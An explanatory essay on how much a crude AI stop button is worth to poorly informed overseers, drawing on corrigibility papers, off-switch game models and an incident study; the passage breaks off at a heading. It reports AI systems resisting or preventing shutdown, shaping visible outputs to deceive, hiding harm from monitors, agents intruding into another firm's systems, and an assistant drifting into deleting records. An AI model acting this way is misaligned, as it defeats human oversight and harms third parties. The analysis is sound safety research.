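# How much a crude AI stop button is worth when its overseers understand little

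## What is a crude stop button, and why is it said to be worthless?

People who run an artificial intelligence (AI) system normally keep some way to halt it, if only by ending the program or cutting the power. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing serious harm, an overseer is the person or body with the right to halt or correct a system. The idea of such oversight is older than the field. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a theoretical paper about a robot that can disable its own off switch, quotes a 1951 radio address in which the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines might outthink their makers. He mentioned "turning off the power" as one way of keeping them subservient.

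A crude stop button gives an overseer the right to halt the whole AI system, but no right or ability to say how it should behave instead. The overseer's only input is a yes or no. People disagree sharply about how much such a button is worth when the overseer understands little of what the system is doing, and some think it is worthless.

### Corrigibility

The dispute belongs to a wider literature on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let its overseers shut it down or change it, and not to undermine them when they try. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the definition from which most later work starts. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI. They took for granted that programmers could stop and modify the systems of their day. Their worry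 was about systems at or beyond human general intelligence, because an agent that pursues almost any goal will do better at it by staying switched on. A corrigible system, on their account, meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
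4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agent it builds has to be corrigible too.

A stop button is a small part of this. Soares and colleagues call shutdown "a brute form of correction". They studied it as a small version of the larger problem, and did not expect anyone to attach literal buttons to real agents. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post that reprints MIRI's online companion to a book, says MIRI somewhat wishes it had not framed the problem as normal operation versus shutdown. MIRI had wanted an AI that would take one more yes-or-no answer from humans into its preferences, and keep doing so.

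Others use "corrigibility" far more broadly. Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, keep him informed about its behaviour, spare him unpleasant surprises and leave him in effective control. He mentions respect for an off-switch as an example of the narrow behaviours that other discussions have focused on. A system that was corrigible in Christiano's sense would give its overseers much of the understanding they lack, while a crude stop button gives them none. The objection and the reply below both concern overseers who have the button and stay poorly informed.

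### Whether it works, and whether anyone knows when to press it

Whether pressing a stop button stops the system and whether anyone knows when to press it are separate questions, though discussions of off switches often conflate them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) distinguishes them formally. In its model, an AI system acts, a human observes something and decides whether to request shutdown, the system shuts down or continues, and the human ends up better or worse off. The paper's running example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Such a chatbot might manipulate the person into staying, or open a new chat window when asked to stop.

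They define three properties. H = 0 means a request to shut down, S = 0 means an actual shutdown, and U is the human's utility, where zero is neutral.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. Whenever the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, the expected value of U is lower if the system carries on than if it stops.
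- Caution: the expected value of U under shutdown is at least zero. This closes a loophole, because a system could otherwise make itself so indispensable that no sensible person would dare to stop it.

When all three hold, the human's expected utility cannot fall below zero. Wherever carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks for a stop and an obedient system complies. Everywhere else, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which has an expected utility of zero or more under the caution condition. Without vigilance, this guarantee fails even if the system is perfectly obedient. The expectation in the definition of vigilance also depends on what the system will actually do, so a person who cannot work that out from what they see may not press the button when they should.

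Vigilance does not strictly require understanding, though. Carey and Everitt point out that a person with any amount of information can be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time. More information lets them be vigilant with fewer requests. An ignorant overseer can therefore have safety, but would never get any use out of the system.

Most alarm about off switches is that an AI will resist shutdown, or copy itself so widely that no central switch exists. But overseers also have to know when to use the switch. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, lists ways an AI might defeat its switch, then adds that people may realise their mistake too late to pull one, "even if there is one to pull". Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses plans to shut an AI down once it is judged dangerously capable, and warns that by the time the danger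 is plain, the AI may already be able to prevent its own shutdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a switch that would halt AI development across a country or the world. It lists when to press that switch as a separate research question from how to build it, and treats the timing as especially difficult because it has to be judged in advance, since "humanity loses" if the press comes too late.

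### The objection

Suppose, then, that the button works every time. According to the objection, the right to press it is still worthless to people who are far less capable than the system. The argument has four steps:

1. The plans of a sufficiently capable system exceed human understanding.
2. So its overseers cannot tell its good plans from its bad ones.
3. So their presses carry no information about whether a plan is harmful.
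4. So the right to press adds nothing to what they would have had without it.

A press of the stop button carries "no information" when the overseer is equally likely to stop harmful and harmless actions. The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that an overseer stops in time, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they stop. The overseer's discernment, their ability to tell harmful conduct from harmless, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose ten of a hundred actions are harmful, and an overseer halts three in ten of both the harmful and the harmless ones, so their discernment is zero. They stop three harmful actions and 27 harmless ones. One in ten of the halted actions is harmful, the same proportion as in the original hundred, so a bystander who heard that the overseer had pressed the button would learn nothing about whether the action was harmful.

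The fullest case for the opening steps is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that an AGI searches through options that people do not, so nobody can check in their head all the possibilities it considers. Its outputs also take effect through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly know. He concludes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". Even full disclosure would not necessarily help. Someone from the thirteenth century who was shown a correct design for an air conditioner still could not see why cold air comes out, because the design exploits regularities of nature they have never heard of.

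Yudkowsky thinks that limiting the system to plans people can follow, an obvious way around this problem, would defeat the purpose. He says an AI whose plans you can fully understand before it executes them is much weaker than humans in that domain, and so cannot perform the single act he believes somebody must perform, one large enough to prevent everyone else from building a lethal AI. He adds that a system that understands its own strategic position can choose its visible outputs to deceive. His arguments are about vetting a plan before anyone acts on it. The objection to the stop button applies the same reasoning to a person who stands at the button while the system runs.

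The worry is that the owners of a kill switch on a smarter-than-human system are betting that they will see the problem before the system can stop them from pressing the switch, or from wanting to, which has the same effect. Against a much cleverer opponent, that looks like a bad bet for large stakes, however many precautions they have taken. Formal theory was slow to address the gap in knowledge between humans and AI. Garber, Subramani and colleagues observe in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier work on the shutdown problem assumed that humans know everything the AI knows.

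A milder version of the objection allows that overseers see something. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum essay, considers engineers who repair an AI step by step with its cooperation. Its author expects them to fix "all the detectable problems" quickly, then stop making progress before they reach the main ones. The essay compares them to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. The builder can find and fix leaks and drag there, but must rely on theory to predict how the hull will fare in a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The essay argues that no adequate theory exists for AI. Worse, the easiest repair is to train the system on examples of the bad behaviour, which can remove the symptom but leave its cause, so the engineers lose their evidence as well. The author grants that every problem caught improves the odds a little, but expects the gains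 to level off very soon.

### The reply

Even if overseers understand little and will continue to, there are three objections to the argument, each to a different part of it.

One part appeals to flagrant warning signs, meaning evidence of danger that a non-expert can recognise without understanding the system's reasoning. A villager who knows no chemistry can tell that the people who drank from the well are ill. Defenders of corrigibility similarly argue that overseers can switch off a corrigible system after it has taken a few murderous actions, whereas an incorrigible one carries on after they have asked it to stop. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a blog essay, describes a corrigible AI that decides it should tile the universe with paperclips, asks whether people really want that, and changes its strategy "when everyone starts screaming". A crude button doesn't require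 the AI to ask first or to find another strategy. The people screaming haven't checked the plan. If such cases occur, overseers who can't judge most plans can still press the button more often when something is wrong, so step 3 does not follow from step 2.

The second part of the reply is that pressing the button halts whatever the system was doing and gives people time to investigate, call in others or simply wait. They can press it because they are uneasy, without having reached a verdict on the system's plan. Some advocates similarly see corrigibility in general as a way to get through a period of acute danger, and leave open whether it would make a good permanent arrangement.

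A stop button can also have option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, even if nobody ever presses it. The MIRI material in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* starts from the premise that developers will not get an AI's goals exactly right on the first attempt, even in the most optimistic case, and describes corrigibility as "a sort of safety net" that would let them test and improve a system in potentially dangerous settings. A working button lets developers change their minds instead of being committed to whatever goals their system turned out to have, which is a reason to doubt that the right to press it adds nothing.

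Objectors reply to the murder example that a system might hide the poison until everyone has drunk it, leaving no early victims to give warning. Defenders answer that a system which believes it is serving people well has no motive to hide what it does, so its harmful acts should be visible. Objectors may accept the point about motive and still doubt the visibility, because a sufficiently advanced system could act too fast or too strangely for anyone to recognise the harm. Much of the disagreement is about whether people would notice danger from a very capable system in time to press the button.

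### Four kinds of overseer

The button's worth also depends on who holds it. "Poorly informed" overseers can have quite different levels of competence, and an argument that is sound for some can fail for others, so it helps to distinguish four levels.

An informed overseer judges most cases correctly. For example, a driving instructor with a second brake pedal can recognize dangerous turns before they happen. She brakes for nearly all of them and doesn't brake for the learner's clumsy but harmless gear changes.

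A flagrant-only overseer sees only flagrant warning signs. He is like a train passenger who can reach the emergency handle but knows nothing about signalling or axle bearings. He will miss a cracked rail a mile ahead, but he will notice smoke in the carriage or a coat caught in the door. His hit rate may be low, but he rarely pulls the handle when nothing is wrong.

Step 3 of the objection describes an uninformed overseer, who presses the stop button no better than chance. A small child playing with an escalator's emergency button might likewise press it just as someone's scarf gets caught, but only by coincidence. The overseer's hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so discernment is zero.

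The system controls what a misled overseer sees. She is like an investor who can withdraw her money any day, but whose only evidence is a fraudster's monthly statement. Even if she reads it carefully, she leaves her savings with him while he spends them, and if he criticizes an honest fund where she also has money, she may withdraw it. A misled overseer's discernment can likewise fall below zero, meaning that she is more likely to press the stop button when nothing is wrong than when something is.

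## How little can an overseer understand before the button is worth nothing?

A stop button's value depends on what is at stake in the jobs it stops, as well as on how well its overseer can tell harmful jobs from harmless ones. An overseer who halts twenty harmless jobs for every harmful one may still be worth having, depending on what the harmless jobs would have earned and how much damage the harmful one would have done. A small model from game theory lets us calculate this.

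### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, describes a robot that works for a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but is unsure how much good or harm its next action would do. Call the action's worth to her U, which is positive for a helpful action and negative for a harmful one. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass her, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either presses the off switch or lets the action go ahead. Switching off counts as zero, whoever does it. The human therefore gets:

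| Robot's move | She presses the switch | She lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Only waiting gives the human a say, so the paper compares waiting with the better of the other two moves. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U, and let E[...] stand for an average over all the actions the robot might propose. Then

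Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the average result when the robot waits for her. The second is what she would get if she had no say, which is E[U] if the robot always acts or zero if it never does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use Δ to measure the robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone. Because the robot in this game values exactly what the human values, Δ also measures how much better off she is with the switch. The subtracted term is then her fallback, the better of running the system unchecked and never running it. The paper averages over the robot's beliefs about its actions, but measuring the button's real worth requires averaging over what the robot would in fact do.

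With a perfect human, Δ is above zero whenever the robot could propose either a helpful or a harmful action, because she blocks the harmful ones and allows the rest. If every action were helpful, or every action harmful, the switch would gain her nothing, since the fallback would always be right.

Suppose her presses have nothing to do with U, so that she allows every action with the same probability p. The average result is p × E[U], which lies between E[U] and zero and so cannot exceed the larger of the two. If running the system unchecked is worth 310, a human who presses the button based on a coin toss gets 155 on average. The objection is right in this case, because presses that are unrelated to harm never beat the fallback, however dangerous the system is.

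An uninformed overseer can at least avoid doing worse than the fallback by not pressing at random. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse supervisor with no background in robotics. A robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. The robot can tell from its sensors whether the shelf bracket is sound, but she can't read them and puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30%. She gains 430 if the bracket holds and loses 840 if it doesn't, which averages to +49, so she lets the robot go ahead. She would refuse if she put the chance of a bad bracket above about 34%. In both cases the button is worth nothing, because her decision doesn't depend on whether the bracket is actually sound.

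In Tong's model, her button would gain value if the robot asked for approval only when it knew the bracket was bad. She could then treat each request as a warning and act on it without knowing anything about brackets. This depends on the robot reporting its own bad proposals.

### Two conditions

Most people are neither perfect judges nor random ones, and they may be much better at judging helpful actions than harmful ones, or the reverse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for this. In its version of the game, the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is helpful, the average gain from helpful actions, the average loss from harmful ones, the chance that the human decides correctly when the action is helpful, and the chance that the human decides correctly when it is harmful.

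Their formula for waiting is worth deriving again, because the printed one contains a slip. An action can go ahead in two ways. Either it is helpful and the human rightly allows it, or it is harmful and she wrongly allows it. Everything she stops counts as zero. The average result of waiting is therefore

(chance helpful × chance she allows it × average gain) − (chance harmful × chance she allows it × average loss)

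The last term of the printed theorem uses the probability that the human judges a harmful action correctly, but the paper's proof uses the probability that she judges it wrongly. The printed version can't be right, because under it a human who never made mistakes would suffer the full loss from every harmful action she stopped, and would be no better off than with no switch. A later corollary drops a term, and as printed it implies that no human could judge so badly that the robot should act without her.

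The corrected formula is easier to use with shorter symbols:

- q is the share of actions that are harmful.
- L is the average loss from a harmful action, and G the average gain from a harmless one.
- h is the severity-weighted hit rate, the share of the total harm that the overseer stops in time.
- f is the false-alarm rate, as before.

The weighting in h departs slightly from Wängberg and colleagues, whose formula holds only if the human is as likely to catch a small harm as a large one. (If harmless actions differed much in value, f would need weighting too.) Understanding is not the only thing that affects h. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats monitoring AI systems as a problem of picking out signals, also lists poor interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention as reasons people miss those signals.

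With a button, the average result per action is (1 − q)(1 − f)G − q(1 − h)L. Running the system unchecked yields (1 − q)G − qL, and never running it yields zero. Comparing these gives two conditions. The button beats running the system unchecked if

qhL > (1 − q)fG

so the harm that the overseer prevents has to exceed the good work that they interrupt. The button beats never running the system if

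(1 − q)(1 − f)G > q(1 − h)L

so the good work that survives has to exceed the harm that slips through.

A button adds value only if it meets both conditions. Medicine has a similar double test for diagnostic tools. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on software that screens patients for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as clinically valuable only when it does better than both treating everyone and treating no one.

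*The Off-Switch Game* gives an example of a button that would be worse than having no button. An autonomous car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and the paper argues that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car seldom goes wrong, so q is small. The toddler would not recognise a fault and may well press the button for fun, so h is low and f is high.

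### A thousand tasks

Suppose a system carries out 1,000 tasks. Of these, 950 are worth +1 each, 48 go mildly wrong and are worth −5 each, and 2 are catastrophes worth −200 each. Running the system unchecked yields 950 − 240 − 400 = 310. Never running it yields 0, so the fallback is to run it unchecked, which is worth 310. A perfect overseer would stop all 50 harmful tasks and get 950, a gain of 640.

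For any other overseer, the button's residual value is their gain over 310 as a share of that 640. Weather forecasters use a similar measure. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, reports the expense a forecast saves, compared with always assuming the same outcome, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save.

An overseer who recognizes only flagrant harm might miss all 48 mild harms, catch one of the two catastrophes, and mistakenly stop 19 good tasks (2%). That raises the total from 310 to 310 + 200 − 19 = 491, a gain of 181 and a residual value of 28%. The table compares this with plausible figures for the other levels of competence.

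| Overseer | Tasks they stop | Total | Gain over fallback | Residual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All 50 harmful tasks | 950 | 640 | 100% |
| Informed | Both catastrophes, 40 mild harms, 19 good tasks | 891 | 581 | 91% |
| Flagrant-only | 1 catastrophe, 19 good tasks | 491 | 181 | 28% |
| Uninformed | 2% of all tasks, at random (average result) | 304 | −6 | 0 |
| Misled | No harmful tasks, 19 good tasks | 291 | −19 | 0 |

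A loss counts as a residual value of zero because people could take the button away from that overseer. The last row also covers a flagrant-only overseer who happens to catch neither catastrophe but still raises the false alarms, so the button loses 19.

If all harmful tasks count equally, the flagrant-only overseer has zero discernment, the same as the uninformed overseer. They stop one of the 50 harmful tasks, a hit rate of 2%, and they also stop 2% of the good tasks. One of the 20 tasks they halt is harmful, the same 5% as in the original thousand, so their presses carry no information about whether a task is harmful. The presses do carry some information about how bad a task might be, because one in 20 of the halted tasks is a catastrophe, compared with one in 500 overall. Weighted by severity, this overseer's hit rate is 200/640, or 31%.

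This is a problem for the last step of the objection, which concludes that the button is worthless because its presses are uninformative. That conclusion can be false even when the presses are uninformative. The proof about random presses requires them to be unrelated to both the presence and the size of the harm.

This overseer loses 19 to false alarms, so the button is worth using only if they prevent more than 19 in harm. With a 5% chance of catching each catastrophe, they would prevent 20 on average. An overseer could therefore miss every mild harm and 19 out of 20 catastrophes and still roughly break even, as long as they rarely stopped good work.

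The same overseer's button can be worth nothing if the system is more dangerous. Suppose 10 of the thousand tasks are catastrophes, 48 are mild harms as before, and 942 are good. Running the system unchecked now yields −1,298, so the fallback is to leave it off, which yields zero. An overseer who again catches half the catastrophes and stops 2% of the good tasks raises the total to about −317. That prevents 1,000 in damage, but leaving the system off would still be better, so the residual value is zero. To do better than leaving it off, this overseer would have to catch at least seven of the ten catastrophes, and catching seven would give a residual value of about 9%.

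That verdict assumes people can choose never to run the system. If a company will run it regardless, the overseer's button only has to be better than running the system unchecked, and it is, by about 981. Some of the disagreement over crude stop buttons may come from people comparing them with different alternatives.

### How dangerous the system is

Both conditions can be put in terms of a single ratio. Let k be the total harm that the system would do if it ran unchecked, divided by the total good: k = qL / ((1 − q)G). The button is worth having if

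f/h < k < (1 − f)/(1 − h)

For the flagrant-only overseer who caught one catastrophe of two, h is 0.31 and f is 0.02. Their button adds value when the potential harm is between 6% and 143% of the potential good. If the system is safer than that, their false alarms waste more than the button saves. If it is more dangerous, they miss too much harm and the system should stay off. The first batch of a thousand tasks had a ratio of 67%, which is within the range. The more dangerous batch had a ratio of 238%, above the overseer's upper limit of 177% for that batch. When h equals f, both ends of the range are 100%, so the button adds no value for any system.

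Within the range, the residual value is h − f/k if k is at most 1, and (1 − f) − (1 − h)k if k is larger. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes*, a paper on medical statistics, has an equivalent pair of formulas, one for patients whom doctors would otherwise leave alone and one for patients they would otherwise treat. The residual value peaks at k = 1, where both formulas give h − f. So a poor overseer's button is worth most when the harm and the good are about equal, which is also when people without a button would find it hardest to decide whether to run the system.

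Because of the upper limit, a crude button is unlikely to make a very dangerous system acceptable. If the potential harm is 100 times the potential good, the overseer has to stop more than 99% of the harm, which seems far beyond someone who notices only obvious warning signs. A pessimist who expects that much harm can say without contradiction that the button is worthless and that nobody should run the system.

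### Better than chance, and still a loss

At the other end of the range, an overseer can judge better than chance and still do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found this with software monitors that watch a simulated robot arm and raise an alarm when an attempt at a task seems to be failing. Each alarm stops the attempt and starts a new one. The paper calculates a break-even false-alarm rate, based on the same comparison as the condition for beating an unchecked system.

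In the main tests, 11% to 14% of attempts failed. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worse than no detector if it also interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded. One real monitor flagged 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when stopping saved little. Acting on its alarms would have helped only if it raised them on fewer than about 1% of successful attempts. It raised them on about 7%, so acting on them was worse than ignoring them.

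Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared 15 pairings of monitor and test set. None of the pairings showed a saving over never intervening, though in five the monitor did better than random alarms raised equally often. Beating random alarms was a weak test, because a monitor they had deliberately reversed also passed it.

These robots failed only by timing out, so stopping them could save only some wasted time. When the researchers weakened the robots so that they failed more often, one type of monitor reduced losses in three of six tests, as the formula predicts. When the stakes are high, a stop button can also be worth using despite more false alarms. In the first batch of a thousand tasks, stopping a single catastrophe would make up for false alarms on as many as 21% of the good tasks.

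### The noisy human

*The Off-Switch Game* has its own model of an imperfect human, and defenders of the stop button might be tempted to cite it. This human allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how poor the overseer's judgement is. At β = 0 she makes no errors, and as β grows without limit her decisions approach a coin toss. For any value in between, she errs less often when the stakes are higher. With β = 50, she lets through a task that does 5 units of harm about 48% of the time, but a catastrophe that does 200 units of harm less than 2% of the time.

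The reply appeals in part to flagrant warning signs, and this formula assumes that overseers would notice them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose it as a very simple model of a person who sometimes errs in "unimportant" situations, and they say that real human decisions are complex and hard to model. The objection is that overseers may be blind to the largest harms, perhaps because the plans that cause them are the hardest to follow. The noisy-human formula rules this out by assumption, so results derived from it can't show that poorly informed people would catch a catastrophe.

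Even with this assumption in its favour, the button does poorly. In the first batch of a thousand tasks, running unchecked yields 310, and a human with β = 50 raises that to about 359, a gain of 49 and a residual value of 8%. She stops nearly every catastrophe, but she also stops about half of the good tasks, because each is worth so little that she is almost guessing. The flagrant-only overseer stops only half of the catastrophes but does much better by leaving good work alone. At β = 100, the noisy human still stops 88% of catastrophes, but her total is about 313, barely more than running unchecked.

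The paper also derives a formula for the case where U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply her willingness to allow an action rises with its worth, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the fallback. The first term is what she gains because her overrides aren't random, and it grows with the spread of the stakes. The second is what she would lose if they were random. If on average she is no more willing to allow good actions than bad ones, so that E[π′] is zero or less, the button cannot be worth anything.

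However, a bell curve fits rare catastrophes poorly. In the first batch of a thousand tasks, the standard deviation is about 9, so a loss of 200 is about 22 standard deviations below the mean. Such a loss would practically never happen on a bell curve, yet two of them account for most of the harm in the example. The formula with separate gains and losses avoids this problem because it works for any distribution of stakes, as long as h is weighted by severity.

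### What a single decision leaves out

The off-switch game ends after one decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a multi-step model, contains it as a special case in which the human always reviews the robot's request and play stops as soon as the action or the shutdown occurs. Repetition can help a poorly informed overseer. If Tong's supervisor oversees the same robot and shelf repeatedly, she knows after one accident to refuse the next request, because a bad bracket makes the robot drop or topple something in 90% of attempts and a sound bracket never does. She doesn't need to know anything about brackets. But she has to go through the first accident to learn this, so repetition doesn't help when the harm leaves no second attempt.

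The thousand-task example also favors the button by assuming that each press halts a single task, when a crude stop button halts the whole system. The flagrant-only overseer pressed 20 times and gained 181. If each press also prevented nine further good tasks while people restarted the system, the overseer would lose another 180, leaving a gain of 1.

The game also makes timing easier than it may be in practice. The robot announces its action and waits, whereas a person at a real button may be watching a system that is already running. A stop that comes after the damage counts as a miss, even if the overseer recognised the danger. Switching off is also worth exactly zero, so the game leaves out any harm from an abrupt halt and any benefit from using the pause to investigate.

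Finally, the game's robot shares the human's aims. A system with other aims might learn what its overseer can recognise and avoid doing it where the overseer can see, which would lower h without making the system any safer. Overseers who cannot judge the system's plans would struggle to notice the change, because they cannot easily count the harmful plans they have missed.

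## Do people notice flagrant danger, and do they stop it?

The flagrant-only overseer's catch rate in the thousand-task example, one catastrophe out of two, was an assumption. We can expect something similar of real people only if an AI system's dangerous conduct looks dangerous to people who don't understand the system, if they see it while they can still prevent the harm, and if somebody who sees it then presses the button.

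Computer security vendors also separate noticing danger from stopping it. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that halts misbehaving AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of another security firm, Mitiga, told Cybernews that such a switch works only if a team can detect the harmful behaviour, identify the responsible agent and step in before the damage happens.

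These requirements multiply. Suppose 80% of the total harm comes from conduct that a non-expert could recognise at some point, 60% of that becomes recognisable in time, and people press the button in half of those cases. The severity-weighted hit rate is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, even though each share is at least half. In the first batch of a thousand tasks, the flagrant-only overseer roughly broke even by catching 5% of the catastrophes, which would take three equal shares of about 37%. In the more dangerous batch, it had to catch 70%, which would take three equal shares of about 89%.

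### What stopped 1,213 AI incidents

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) contains the widest count of real and missed stops. Perez, a law professor, examined about 1,400 reported incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a necessary part. For each incident, Perez asked what had stopped the system or, if nothing had, whether anything could have.

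A copy from May 2026 held 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to work out the coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, and neither saw the other's answers. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

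| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| Nothing stopped it, though somebody could have | 340 | 28% |
| Nothing stopped it; a stop was possible, but the means or the authority was missing | 632 | 52% |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Technical cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch, account for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, agencies, courts and hosting providers were responsible for the rest. Perez classed none of the incidents as impossible to stop in principle.

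The models that did the coding gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether the AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped it, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez points out that kappa looks low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But the models could also agree and be wrong. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the codes for five.

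The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop holds up fairly well. Perez counted the remaining doubtful cases as stops, and counting them the other way raises the share without a stop to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, the share is 82.6%. The division of the 972 incidents without a stop is much less reliable. The models disagreed on whether 273 of them belonged with the 340 where a stop was available but unused or with the other 632. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, so the 340 is more likely to be too high than too low.

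Four in five incidents went unstopped, but this doesn't refute the reply, because most of those incidents had no overseer with a working stop button. Of the 632, 506 lacked anyone with the legal authority to order or carry out a stop. Many of these involve deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spread through online platforms, which the coding rules put in that group by convention. A person depicted in a deepfake had no button to press, so these cases don't show that people fail to use one.

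### Does the danger show?

Some AI failures take no expertise to recognise. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began posting racist and antisemitic messages. Other failures are not visible to a layperson. COMPAS, software that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, influenced bail and sentencing decisions in American courts for years. Critics documented a racial skew in its scores, but a judge cannot see the skew in one defendant's score because it appears only across many defendants.

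People can also notice a warning sign and misread it. Perez quotes a finding about DuPont's chemical plant at La Porte, where trained operators saw high pressure in some equipment and blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate, which they took to be mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. An overseer who has put up with an AI system's harmless quirks for months could easily mistake the first serious warning for another quirk.

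The most encouraging recent case for the reply is from July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. According to Perez, it did so without knowing the source, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face's staff could hardly have judged the plans of a system they had not identified, but they saw activity that did not belong in their network and acted on that.

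This counts against the claim that people must follow a system's reasoning before they can usefully interfere with it. It is weaker evidence about overseers who know little in general, because the people who noticed were security specialists who had their own AI agents to help and knew well what normal activity on their machines looked like. They also found the intrusion after it had begun. Hugging Face, the victim, had no button that could halt the attacking agents. OpenAI could halt them, but did not connect its agents with the attack until after Hugging Face had dealt with it.

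An overseer can go much longer without any warning. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until August. For at least a month its staff had nothing to react to, however able they were, and by the time they found out, it was too late for a stop button to prevent the access.

Both incidents came to light, but nobody can list the ones that never do. Perez's counts are therefore limited evidence about whether danger is noticeable, because the database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. It could contain only visible dangers even if most dangers were invisible. A system that hid its warning signs would widen the gap between recorded and actual dangers.

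### Does it show in time?

Often the first flagrant sign of danger is the harm itself. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child, causing a scrape and minor bruises. The robot resumed its patrol once the way was clear, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez records this as an incident without a stop, under the rule that withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. The same rule applies to the hit rate.

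The record doesn't seem to follow the rule consistently, though. It counts Uber's 2018 suspension of self-driving tests as a stop, even though one of the cars had already struck and killed a pedestrian. The suspension may well have saved someone else, but it came too late for her, just as the docking of the robots came too late for the child. If other cases resemble Uber's, people stopped the reported harm itself in fewer than 20% of the incidents, perhaps far fewer.

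A late stop can still prevent repeats of a moderate harm, as with the warehouse supervisor and the bad shelf bracket, but it is no use against a single catastrophe. Perez finds that courts and agencies do best with large public harms that are already visible, and that they are weak at stopping small harms before they add up and catastrophes that unfold faster than anyone can build a case.

A warning can come too late because the AI acts too fast. Perez imagines a financial agent that sells off a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations. Each confirmation is clear, but by the time the client has understood the first one, the agent has sold the whole portfolio.

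A warning can also come late because of gradual drift, in which a system moves away from its assignment in small steps, none of which looks alarming. Suppose a firm asks an AI assistant to free up space on its shared drive. The assistant deletes duplicate files, then old drafts, then folders that nobody has opened for a year, then folders that only former employees used, one of which holds the only copy of the pension records. Each step resembles the one before it, so a manager who was happy with the last deletion has little reason to object to the next.

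An overseer who watches for sudden changes will miss gradual drift. Suppose the manager would react to any step that took the assistant 10 units further from what the firm wanted, but the assistant moves 2 units at a time. After 20 steps, it is 40 units away and the manager has not reacted. A manager who compared the twentieth step with the original request would see the full 40-unit difference. That comparison requires a record of the request and the patience to go back to it, but little understanding of how the assistant works.

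Perez considers drift the common failure of AI agents in realistic settings, more common than dramatic cases of a system resisting shutdown. There is some evidence that drift can be detected early. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple software monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they occurred. This does not establish that stopping the agent at each alarm would have improved the outcome. The robot-arm monitor described earlier also caught most failures, yet acting on its alarms was worse than ignoring them.

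### Does anyone press?

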